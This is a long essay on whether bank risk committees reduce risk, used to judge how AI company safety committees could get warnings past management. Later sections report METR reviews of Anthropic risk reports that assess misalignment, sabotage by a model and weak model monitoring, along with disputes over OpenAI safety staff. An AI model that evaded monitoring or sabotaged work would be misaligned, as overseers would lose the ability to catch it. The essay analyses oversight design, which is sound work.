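The researchers then followed large banks from 2003 to 2018 and compared each bank before and after it set up a committee, adjusting for changes that affected all banks in a given year. They treated committees set up before 2010 as voluntary and those set up in 2010 or later as mandated.

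Banks that were required to set up risk committees showed no significant change in any measure of risk or performance after doing so. Among banks that set them up voluntarily, tail risk fell, but volatility rose, and return on equity and share returns fell.

Volatility reflects every trading day, while tail risk reflects only the worst dozen or so in a year, so a bank can have higher volatility and lower tail risk if its shares move more on ordinary days but fall less on the worst ones. That is arguably the right pattern for a committee meant to prevent disasters, but the abstract's unqualified claim that voluntary adopters had "lower risk" is still a stretch.

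To judge whether a bank earned enough for the risk it took, the researchers used the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (return on the shares − return on a risk-free investment) ÷ standard deviation of the share return

Suppose a bank's shares return 9% a year with a standard deviation of 20%, and safe government debt pays 3%. The ratio is (9 − 3) ÷ 20 = 0.3. If the standard deviation fell to 15% and returns stayed the same, the ratio would be 0.4. It would also be 0.4 if the standard deviation rose to 30% and returns rose to 15%, so a higher ratio does not necessarily mean a safer bank.

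The benefits were clearest where committees had expertise. The researchers measured expertise as the share of members who had served on another firm's risk committee, worked elsewhere as a finance chief or treasurer, or held an MBA or a master's degree in finance. They excluded members who also sat on the audit committee.

| | Voluntary adopters | Mandated adopters |
|---|---|---|
| After setting up a committee | Lower tail risk, higher volatility, lower share returns and return on equity | No significant change |
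| With more risk expertise on the committee | Fewer overdue loans, higher Sharpe ratio | Higher loan losses, higher profits |

Among banks that set up a risk committee voluntarily, going from no experts on the committee to half was associated with a fall of 0.25 percentage points in seriously overdue loans as a share of assets. That is large compared with the 2006 average of 0.5% for banks with a committee, but more expertise was not associated with lower tail risk. At banks that were required to set up a committee, more expertise was associated with higher loan losses and higher profits, as one would expect if the experts had helped those banks take more risk.

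Risk committees may not have caused any difference between voluntary and mandated adopters. A board that sets up a committee and fills it with experts may already have decided to be more careful, and may have changed its lending and its managers at the same time. Using 2010 to separate the two groups is also imprecise. Senator Schumer had proposed mandatory risk committees in May 2009, so a bank that set one up later that year may have been anticipating the law. Some "mandated" adopters would probably have acted anyway, since 54% of the smaller banks in the sample had a risk committee by 2018 even though they were below the threshold.

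In an earlier version of the paper, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) emphasized the average result, that establishing a committee did not reduce a bank's risk, rather than the split. Other evidence is less favorable to voluntary committees. Hines and Peters, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, studied financial institutions that formed risk committees voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic.

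The null result for banks that were required to set up risk committees is better supported, because two research teams reached it with somewhat different methods. But the teams studied many of the same banks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

### Inside the committees

One possible explanation for the null result is that the committees existed only on paper. To find out what the committees did, Stulz and colleagues interviewed 19 risk committee chairs at financial firms in 2017, 14 of them at banks. The interviews averaged more than two hours, and the researchers promised anonymity.

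The chairs described their committees as more than a formality. Their main contact at the bank was the chief risk officer, whom they spoke to outside meetings without the chief executive present. Several stressed that a good relationship with this officer meant they heard bad news sooner. One compared the audit committee to watching the rear-view mirror and the risk committee to looking through the windscreen. No chair wanted to hand the job back to the audit committee, even where the law had prompted the bank to create a risk committee.

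The chairs reported little open conflict with management. They rated how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy at an average of 1.7, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. They also found it easy to stay out of management's job, rating the difficulty at 1.25 out of 5. The low rate of disagreement could mean that managers anticipate objections and fix problems before the meeting, or that the committee rarely objects. It isn't clear from the interviews which is true, and the difference matters a great deal for a safety committee that may have to delay a product.

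The chairs estimated that their committees spent an average of 54% of meeting time on regulatory matters: preparing for inspections, dealing with the results of the last one, and reviewing stress tests. Chairs at larger banks found the burden heavier. The researchers also used two language models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the bank transcripts. Both models classified mandated tasks as time-consuming in most transcripts, but their results differed on whether committees still had enough time for new or developing issues. Among the transcripts with a clear answer, the share of committees classified as having enough time was 38% with GPT-5 Mini and 75% with Gemini.

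This is a drawback of a mandate. If half of a quarterly meeting goes to showing regulators that the committee follows the rules, less time is left for a problem that appeared last week. Yet the same regulators give the committee some of its influence. They read its minutes and often meet the chair directly, which makes it harder for a bank to run a committee just for show.

The interviews are useful but probably biased in the committees' favor. The researchers had identified 203 firms with a suitable committee, and those who agreed to talk for two hours may take the work more seriously than the rest. They were also describing their own performance. In the 2022 version, the researchers disclosed that one of them chaired a bank's board and that two others had done consulting work in finance or banking.

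### The study that found lower risk

Jiang and Ji (2023) studied the same law in *Risk management committee and bank performance* and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that setting up a risk committee reduced bank risk, improved loan quality and raised profits. Risk fell further where committees were larger, met more often and had more independent members. The effect was also stronger at banks with a wider mix of assets.

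They combined difference-in-differences with an instrumental variable. An instrument is something outside a bank's control that pushes it towards having a committee but does not affect its risk in any other way. Here Dodd-Frank supplied the push. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

Effect of a committee = extra change in risk caused by the law ÷ extra share of banks with a committee because of the law

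In a hypothetical example, the law lowers volatility by 0.2 points on average at the banks it covers and raises the share of those banks with a committee by 50 percentage points. Each new committee then accounts for a drop of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 points.

The division makes sense only if the law changed risk solely through committees. That is a strong assumption, because Dodd-Frank also introduced stress tests and trading limits. If those rules reduced risk more at the covered banks than at the comparison banks, the method would attribute the difference to committees. Balasubramanyan and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing large banks with other large banks. Their design is more convincing on this point, but it left them with only 14 treated banks, which made a small benefit harder to detect.

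The studies may also disagree because they measure the effect at different groups of banks. An instrumental variable estimates the effect at banks that set up a committee only because of the law. Stulz and colleagues instead counted every bank that set one up from 2010 onwards as mandated, including those that would have done so anyway.

The main finding could also depend on which risk measure a researcher emphasises. In the 2019 working paper, the default measure fell at banks that had to add a committee, which is consistent with Jiang and Ji, but volatility hardly changed.

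The findings on independence, meetings and size need more caution than the overall result, because banks decided for themselves whether to go beyond the legal minimum of quarterly meetings and an independent chair. A bank whose committee met monthly may have been more careful to begin with. More meetings could still help, but the natural experiment cannot show whether they do, because the law did not require some banks to hold twelve a year and others four.

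Other research on the same law makes the favourable result look less certain. *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd–Frank act* reports that complex bank holding companies affected by the law took more credit risk afterwards. The paper suggests that these banks may have lent less carefully and let their risk management become weaker and less independent. This seems to conflict with Jiang and Ji's finding that committees worked best at banks with varied assets, although a complex bank is not quite the same as one with varied assets.

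The mandate probably did little to reduce risk, though it may have helped modestly. The claim that committees made banks substantially safer rests largely on a method that may not separate their effects from those of the rest of Dodd-Frank.

### Why a good committee can leave risk where it was

The mandated committees may still have been useful, since a well-run committee can lead a bank to take more risk as well as less. If half the banks take more risk and half take less, the average can stay the same even though every committee had an effect.

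Powerful chief executives do not necessarily take too much risk. Stulz and colleagues cite several studies in which entrenched chief executives took less risk, perhaps because people with secure jobs prefer a quiet life. A committee that challenged such an executive would have no reason to ask for more caution.

Oversight can also make people feel safer than they are. Balasubramanyan and colleagues report that Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer, and attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel entitled to take a chance. From the outside, such a bank looks much like one that takes more risk because it has become better at managing it. The difference would show mainly in a crisis, when it is too late to make much use of the information.

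The same confusion could easily arise at an AI company. If a company set up a safety committee and then released models faster because its executives trusted the checks, the number of releases would not show whether the committee was working. A better sign would be whether the worst releases stopped, just as tail risk is a better measure than volatility of a committee meant to prevent disasters. But very bad releases are rare, and AI companies have no daily measure, comparable to a share price, that isolates the danger a model poses to the public.

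Perhaps, too, the committee itself was never the important part. Earlier research scored banks on the overall strength of their risk management, including the standing of the chief risk officer, and did find lower tail risk at banks with higher scores. Dodd-Frank could require a bank to have a committee much more easily than it could make managers listen to the committee.

### Committees set up to keep a promise

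An AI company that creates a safety committee because it promised the White House one in September 2026 is more like a bank that had to set up a risk committee than one that chose to, since it could have created the committee earlier and didn't. If the bank results carry over, the committee's existence is weak evidence that the company will behave differently. OpenAI has had a safety committee since 2024, so it is closer to the 38 comparison banks. Promising to have a committee changes little at OpenAI unless the promise also changes what the committee can do.

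The better results of banks that set up risk committees voluntarily are hard to copy. If those results came from boards that already cared about risk, the same committee will not reproduce them at a company whose board doesn't. A company can keep a promise by recruiting qualified committee members, but among banks required to have a committee, more expertise was associated with higher loan losses.

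Even a legal requirement can leave a committee's purpose vague. Wishnick's *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* examined the charters of risk committees at the 16 largest banking organisations that the Federal Reserve oversees. Ten of the charters did not mention safety, soundness or financial stability, and mostly described procedures. Others were more direct. JPMorgan Chase's charter, for example, gives the committee a duty to try to preserve the safety and soundness of the group's insured banks. An AI company could keep a promise to have a safety committee with either kind of charter, but a committee with only procedures to follow has less to cite when it wants to delay a release.

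Wishnick also describes two required committees that failed badly. At Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, the committee tolerated breaches of important risk controls and approved transactions that left the bank more exposed to rising interest rates. Credit Suisse's American committee allowed lending to a single family's investment firm that cost the bank $5.5 billion. Two cases are too few to estimate how often committees fail, and nobody keeps a list of the disasters that committees prevented. But they do show that a committee required by federal law can still let through the kind of risk it was meant to catch.

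AI safety committees might do better than bank risk committees did on average. By 2010 large banks already had supervisors, capital requirements and internal risk departments, so a new committee was one more check among many. A safety committee at a company with few other outside checks might find more problems that nothing else had caught. It would also start with fewer compliance duties, leaving more of each meeting for discussing the models. But its minutes might go unread outside the company, and management may find it easier to ignore a committee that no regulator is watching.

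A company that promises to create an independent committee still has to decide most of the design, including whether the committee can block a release, how often it meets, and whether it can hire its own experts. These choices are voluntary even when the committee is required, so they are better evidence than the announcement of whether the company wants a check on itself.

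## Whether warnings reach the committee

Because directors on a safety committee do not test models themselves, they depend on the papers management sends them, what people say at meetings, and what staff tell them in private. Management usually controls the first two.

At a bank, most of this information passes through the chief risk officer, who was the main contact for the committee chairs Stulz and colleagues interviewed. The officer collects reports from trading desks and lending units, decides which ones the directors should see, and explains them. This process can fail if traders ignore an officer who has no standing in the bank, because the officer then never learns about a problem. It can also fail if the officer learns about a problem but keeps quiet because the chief executive controls the officer's pay and prospects. Economists have looked for signs of both problems by studying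 the officer's rank and reporting line.

### The rank of the risk officer

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used public filings to score 72 listed US bank holding companies on how seriously they took risk management. These companies held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007, and each received a score for every year it existed between 1994 and 2009. The risk management index has six components.

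| Component | What it records | Average over all banks and years |
|---|---|---|
| Officer present | Whether one person is in charge of risk across the whole bank | 80.6% |
| Executive rank | Whether that person is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| Top-five pay | Whether that person is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| Relative pay | The officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's | 31.3% |
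| Committee experience | Whether any independent member of the risk committee has worked in banking or finance | 30.7% |
| Committee activity | Whether the committee met more often than the average one | 43.9% |

The index uses the risk officer's relative pay as a measure of influence. Banks have to publish pay only for their top five executives, so when the risk officer ranked lower, the researchers assumed pay just below that of the fifth. This overstates the influence of some fairly junior officers and, if anything, should make the index look less useful than it is.

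The researchers combined the components by principal component analysis. Each year they put the six on a common scale (z1 to z6) and found the weighted sum

Index = w1z1 + w2z2 + … + w6z6

that varied most from bank to bank, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Components that tend to occur together receive large weights. This spares the researchers from having to decide whether a title matters more than an extra meeting. But the weights show only which features go together, so a component could have a large weight and do nothing to reduce risk.

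To link the index to risk, they estimated

Tail risk this year = β × Index last year + controls + bank effect + year effect

The average bank's tail risk, meaning its average loss on the worst 5% of trading days, was 4.7%. When the researchers compared different banks, a bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had tail risk about 5% lower. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the difference was about 13%. The average loss on those days would therefore be 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%, a worthwhile but modest improvement.

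In the financial crisis, which was a harder test, banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. Their tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in the index. They also appeared at first to hold fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities that did so much damage, but that link disappeared once the researchers controlled more carefully for bank size. This is awkward because avoiding those securities is the first thing one would hope a strong risk officer would get a bank to do.

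### Which came first

A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also give its risk officer a senior title, even if the officer prevents no losses. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. This removes any permanent difference in culture, but not the effect of a change in attitude, such as when a bank has a scare, cuts its risks, and promotes its risk officer in the same year.

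The banks with the worst losses in 1998, the year of Russia's debt crisis, did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, so scares do not seem to lead reliably to promotions for risk managers. This is only partly reassuring, since it also suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change and affects much else about the bank.

They also used an instrumental variable, the method that Jiang and Ji applied to Dodd-Frank. For each bank, the instrument was the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. Those rises predict the bank's own index but should not directly affect its losses years later. With this method, a higher index was still linked to lower tail risk. However, a 1999 law had let banks into new lines of business, and banks of similar size may have entered the same ones. If so, the instrument partly measures their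 activity in those businesses. The instrument is also only moderately strong. Its F-statistic over the longer period was 9.2, and researchers usually want at least 10.

A last test controlled for each bank's tail risk in the two previous years, in case past losses were driving both the index and current risk. The index still predicted lower tail risk. However, a check on the method gave a p-value of exactly 1, which can mean that the test used too many instruments for the sample size, even though a high p-value on this check is normally reassuring.

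The researchers concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, which seems fair. Their evidence is stronger than a correlation alone but weaker than the evidence on the Dodd-Frank mandate, where Congress forced the change. The two findings are compatible because the law mostly gave banks committees, while four of the index's six components concern the officer.

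Ellul and Yerramilli replaced the index with separate measures of the officer and the committee to see which matters more. In the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a more experienced and active committee, and higher profits with a better-paid officer. Over the longer period, only the officer's pay was related to tail risk, and neither measure was when they compared each bank with itself over time. One reading is that each depends on the other, because a powerful officer needs an attentive committee to report to, and an active committee relies on what the officer brings. The data are too thin to establish that, but they don't support strengthening one and neglecting the other.

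Two smaller findings are relevant to AI companies. Banks with long-serving chief executives had weaker risk management, so the channel for warnings tends to be weakest where the chief executive they might embarrass is most secure. Keys and colleagues, cited by Ellul and Yerramilli, found that mortgage lenders with relatively well-paid risk managers made loans that defaulted less often.

### Whom the officer reports to

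A well-paid risk officer may still report only to the chief executive. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined reporting lines at up to 372 US banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity, mostly in the form of smaller losses, than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or another manager.

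More conventional signs of good governance, namely board independence, board size and the chief executive's shareholding, mostly had no significant relation to performance in the crisis, and sometimes had a negative one. An independent director may not be much use if all their information comes from the chief executive.

This is the most direct bank evidence on reporting lines, but it covers only one crisis. A bank that lets its risk officer report directly to the board probably takes risk seriously in other ways, which could explain the smaller losses. Aebi and colleagues measured returns, not whether these boards heard about problems sooner. Large American banks must now all let the officer report to both the committee and the chief executive, so it would be difficult to repeat the comparison among them.

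### Why a chief executive might keep quiet

Adams and Ferreira, in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), modeled when a chief executive would choose to withhold information from directors. In their model, directors advise the chief executive and also monitor them, which can lead the directors to overrule the chief executive's choice of project. Information makes directors better at both jobs, so a chief executive who wants good advice but also wants to stay in control has to weigh one against the other when deciding what to tell them.

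In a stripped-down version of the argument, the chief executive shares information if

A > p × C

where A is the value of the advice, p is how much sharing raises the chance that the board overrules the chief executive, and C is what that would cost the chief executive. Suppose that A is 4 and C is 20. If sharing with a friendly board raises the chance by 10 percentage points, the expected cost is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the chief executive talks. With a tougher board the chance might rise by 30 points. The expected cost is then 6, and the chief executive says nothing. The tougher board ends up knowing less, and Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendlier to management.

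The argument depends on directors having no good way to learn things for themselves. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas tested how much that matters in *When are outside directors effective?* (2010). After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, new American rules forced some companies to add outside directors, while others already had enough. The researchers judged how hard each company was for an outsider to understand by how many stock analysts followed it, how much those analysts disagreed, and how wrong their forecasts were. Adding outside directors improved performance at companies where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get.

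An unreleased AI model is among the harder things for an independent director to learn about, because no outsider has used it, the tests are technical, and most of the results are on the company's own computers. The finding by Duchin and colleagues implies that adding independent directors in this situation could do harm if nothing else changes. That may not hold for safety, because the study measured profits and share prices, and a director who slows a company down for safety's sake might look bad on both. But the finding still suggests that independence helps a committee much less when the committee has no information of its own.

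A veto gives management more reason to withhold warnings from the committee. A committee with a veto threatens management more than one that can only comment, because it can make the company miss its launch date. Its part-time members may also have little technical advice to offer in exchange. In the model's terms, p and C go up and A goes down. Gaining the power to stop a release could therefore keep the committee from hearing about the releases it ought to stop.

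That is an argument for giving the committee another source of information along with the veto. If the committee might find out anyway, the chief executive shares when

A + q × D > p × C

where q is the chance that the committee discovers the concealment and D is what discovery would cost the chief executive. Let the advice be worth only 1 and the expected cost of sharing be 6, as with the tougher board. If D is 20 and q is 5%, the left side is 2 and the chief executive keeps quiet. If safety staff speak to the committee regularly and q rises to 40%, the left side is 9, and it is better to own up. The numbers are invented, but they show why a direct channel could work even if nobody ever uses it to complain.

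The committee could also treat a missing test result as a bad one. That removes the reward for withholding bad results, provided the members know which tests exist. Or a company could separate advising from monitoring. Adams and Ferreira compared ordinary boards with two-tier systems, such as Germany's, in which a separate supervisory board does the monitoring. OpenAI could divide the work similarly between its advisory group and its board committee, provided the advisory group had to tell the committee what it hears.

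### JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on one portfolio in 2012, even though it had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and many risk limits. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, traded credit derivatives from London, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. According to a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the traders roughly tripled the portfolio to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

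Between January and April the office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times. In January its trades pushed the whole bank over its limit for value at risk, an estimate of the most the bank could lose on all but its worst days. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the limit. A few days later the office switched to a new way of calculating value at risk, which cut the office's figure by about half and ended the breach. JPMorgan's internal task force later found that a spreadsheet behind the new calculation divided by a sum instead of an average, which made markets look less volatile than they were.

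JPMorgan did produce warnings, but each time the people closest to the warning found an answer that satisfied them. The senior risk officer in the Chief Investment Office reported to the head of that office, with only a secondary "dotted line" to the bank's central risk staff. In a review, the bank's directors concluded that management had not told the board's Risk Policy Committee about the portfolio's problems in time.

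Directors had trouble getting the facts even afterwards. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, found in 2013 that senior managers had withheld important facts from the board's audit committee about how the traders had valued the portfolio. JPMorgan admitted wrongdoing and paid about $920 million to American and British regulators.

The JPMorgan failure shows where a good reporting line can break, though a single case cannot show how often committees miss problems. Aebi and colleagues studied the line from the chief risk officer to the board. At JPMorgan the trouble began several levels lower, with a risk officer who reported to the person he was meant to check. Even a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board cannot pass on warnings that are stopped at a lower level.

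When a model fails a safety test, an AI company's staff may decide that the test was badly designed and replace it, much as JPMorgan changed its method in January. Often they will be right, as JPMorgan's staff thought they were. But a committee that sees only the new result learns only that the model passed. If it saw both results, it could at least ask why the company changed the test at that point.

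### What OpenAI's board was not told

In late 2022 Microsoft gave some users in India a version of Bing that ran on an early, unreleased GPT-4. The Deployment Safety Board, the joint panel with OpenAI that was supposed to approve such releases, had not approved the test. Kevin Roose reported this in the *New York Times* in June 2024, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Microsoft first denied the account and then confirmed it.

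OpenAI's directors learned only by chance that somebody had broken a formal approval rule in India. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), an employee stopped a director in the hallway after a board meeting and asked whether the board knew about the breach. It did not, and Altman had not mentioned it.

Hagey describes two other incidents from the same period. Altman told the directors that the joint safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. In 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers did not think GPT-4 Turbo needed to go before the panel. Murati checked with the head of the legal team, who did not know where Altman had got that idea.

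Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. In OpenAI's defence, developers could already use a closely related model, and the company expected ChatGPT to be a modest research preview. The launch is still a good example of how a board can miss a decision that management considers unimportant, even if nobody hides it.

The board removed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the removal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Several of these accounts also come from people who had fallen out with Altman. The account of the India test is the best supported, because Microsoft confirmed it.

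The directors in these cases did not know there was anything to decide, so the outcomes did not depend on how clever or brave they were. It helped when an employee was willing to talk, or when a director asked to see the document instead of accepting a description of it.

Talking to the board could be risky, though. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo about protecting the company's models from espionage and shared it with directors after a major security incident. *OpenAI #8*, a post by the blogger thezvi, summarizes his account, in which the personnel department gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo. Aschenbrenner says that when OpenAI fired him in 2024, it told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned again. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that his concerns had not led to his departure. If his version is right, the company treated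 its own directors as outsiders, and colleagues who heard about it would have learned to go through management.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

A committee can also learn from people outside the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has recently been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, which describe how dangerous the company thinks its models are. The reviews show how much a reader's assessment of that danger depends on which documents the reader gets.

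Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. In October, METR published a response by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

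The difference between those two reasons for a "low" rating matters a great deal to a committee. If a model is safe because it is weak, that reassurance no longer applies once the company builds a stronger one. Directors who saw only the rating would have no reason to expect this.

The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples the public version left out. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a director who read the published report would have had a more favorable view of the monitoring than one who read the internal report, even if every sentence in both was true.

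Jurkovic and colleagues based their review on that one document and called the review fairly lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of it or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing from the company. Still, if a company does veto a review, a committee that relies on published reviews will never know it existed.

In November METR had more access, but Anthropic limited the evidence it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, drew on extensive private data from the company. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, which was a clear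 improvement on October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons for the redactions, but those reasons need not keep the redacted text from its directors, who have a duty to protect the company's secrets. A safety committee should therefore get the unredacted report along with the reviewers' draft, preferably from the reviewers. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in March 2026, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it worked through two versions of the document less than three weeks apart (METR, 2026). A committee that saw both versions could have asked what had changed.

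### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

The researchers and the company disagree about why it happened. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected the explanations that each of the three had given:

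- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, she said, and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not finished doing so.
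- Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. The company said in a public statement, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It has not said publicly what the violations were.

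Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI has not released the details of its investigation, so they would have to take its findings on trust. Companies do have to protect confidential information, and safety researchers can break rules. The three did not all report being given the same reason, which fits OpenAI's account of several separate violations. Korbak's account raises the most concern about warnings because, if it is accurate, his job was to inform an outside investigator and he lost it over how he did so.

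On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They chose these bodies because they "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The three denied leaking to the press concerns about the company's ability to monitor its Astra model. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside reviewers less access, and wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

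The letter does not show whether the committee knew about the dismissals beforehand. If it did not, management removed three people who knew a great deal about a serious incident before the directors responsible for safety could ask why. The effect on other staff doesn't depend much on who is right. An employee deciding whether to mention a worry to a director, or to METR, will consider what seems likely to happen afterward, and OpenAI has offered its staff little reassurance beyond a denial.

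### Channels that do not depend on management

The best-supported change is to give the company a senior head of safety whom only the committee can dismiss. The bank evidence supports having a high-ranking officer with a direct line to the board, but that line is of little use if the chief executive can fire the officer. Swiss banking rules, as published by the accounting firm KPMG, come close to this arrangement by having a bank's board appoint and remove the chief risk officer. At an AI company whose chief executive sits on the board, it would be safer to give that power to the committee. The committee should probably also set the officer's pay, because management could otherwise make the job unpleasant enough that the officer resigns.

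No study has tested this exact arrangement, and it could backfire. If research leaders see the safety head as the committee's spy, they may share less with the safety head, the same problem Adams and Ferreira describe between chief executives and boards. The safety head therefore needs the right to see test results without having to ask for them, and enough rank that research leaders cannot ignore the safety head's questions.

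Private sessions should include people below the safety head. The bank chairs already met their risk officers alone, but at JPMorgan the warning stopped below that level, and the employee who told an OpenAI director about India did so outside official channels. Every month or before each major release, the committee could meet a few of the staff who test models, without managers present. The schedule should be fixed, because if directors call someone in only when they suspect trouble, everyone will know who the source was. The case for these meetings is based on a handful of failures and the model of disclosure, so it is more speculative than the case for a strong risk officer.

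Some information should go to the committee automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether it is worth mentioning:

- test results that reach a threshold in the safety framework, including results the staff think are mistaken
- any change to a test or threshold after a model has failed it, with the old result and the new one
- trials of unreleased models by partners, such as Microsoft's in India
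- the full versions of risk reports and outside reviews

The list has to stay short. Sending directors every result would be an excellent way of hiding the important one.

The committee should also hear the reasons before the company dismisses anyone who tests models or investigates incidents. It doesn't need the power to block the dismissal. If the company had to explain its case to directors, with the evidence, it would find it harder to use a minor rule violation against an inconvenient employee, and it could show when its case was good. Staff also need a way to reach directors anonymously. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for one in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which VentureBeat printed in full. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details of what had gone wrong. That is a reasonable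 complaint about a public letter, but employees could supply those details through a confidential channel.

Better channels help only when somebody has noticed the problem. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. If no one knew, even a safety head who was willing to speak up and could reach the directors privately could not have reported the gap during those eleven months. To find such a gap, someone has to check whether the safeguards are switched on, as internal auditors do in a bank. A safety committee can order that check without waiting for a warning.

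## Whether members understand the risks

Safety committee members have to judge how serious a warning is. Appointing people who know the subject could help, though the evidence from banks gives some reason for caution. Banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it.

### What counts as an expert

Most outside directors of banks have never been a manager or executive at a bank. Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Boards of Banks*, traced the careers of 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks between 2000 and 2020. At the median bank, one outside director in seven had this experience. In 2020 the figure was 17% at US banks and 24% elsewhere. Experienced directors held more board seats than others, which suggests they are in short supply.

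Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, used a much broader definition. As they explained in an earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), an independent director was a financial expert if they had one of these occupations, even if they had since retired from it:

- a job at a bank or another financial firm
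- a finance job at any other company, such as finance chief, treasurer or accountant
- a professorship in finance, accounting, economics or business
- professional investing, for example at a hedge fund

Only 12% of the experts were commercial bankers. An accounting professor counted as much as someone who had spent thirty years managing a bank's loans.

### More experts, more risk

The draft covered US commercial banks, savings institutions and a few investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets from 2003 to 2008, up to 322 firms in a year. On average, experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. About a quarter of the firms had none. JPMorgan Chase had two experts among its 12 independent directors when the crisis began.

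Minton and colleagues tested two opposing ideas. Experts might understand complicated deals well enough to stop the bad ones. Or they might understand that shareholders can gain from risk, because a government that insures deposits or rescues large banks absorbs part of the losses. In simplified form, the shareholders receive

Payoff = the larger of (assets − debts) and 0

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 million. Safe loans would leave it with assets of $100 million, so the shareholders would keep $10 million. Riskier loans would leave it with either $125 million or $65 million, with equal probability. That average of $95 million is worse than the safe result, but the shareholders would get either $35 million or nothing, an average of $17.5 million. If the loans went bad, the deposit insurer would cover the missing $25 million. A director who understands this and works for the shareholders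 has a good reason to vote for the riskier loans.

The results fit the second idea better. Before the crisis, banks with a higher proportion of experts had more volatile stock prices, and their stock did better in 2006. The larger of these banks also held less capital against losses. In 2007 and 2008, bank stock prices fell by 40% on average, and a one standard deviation increase in the proportion of experts went with a further drop of about 5%. Banks with more independent directors had less volatile stock prices.

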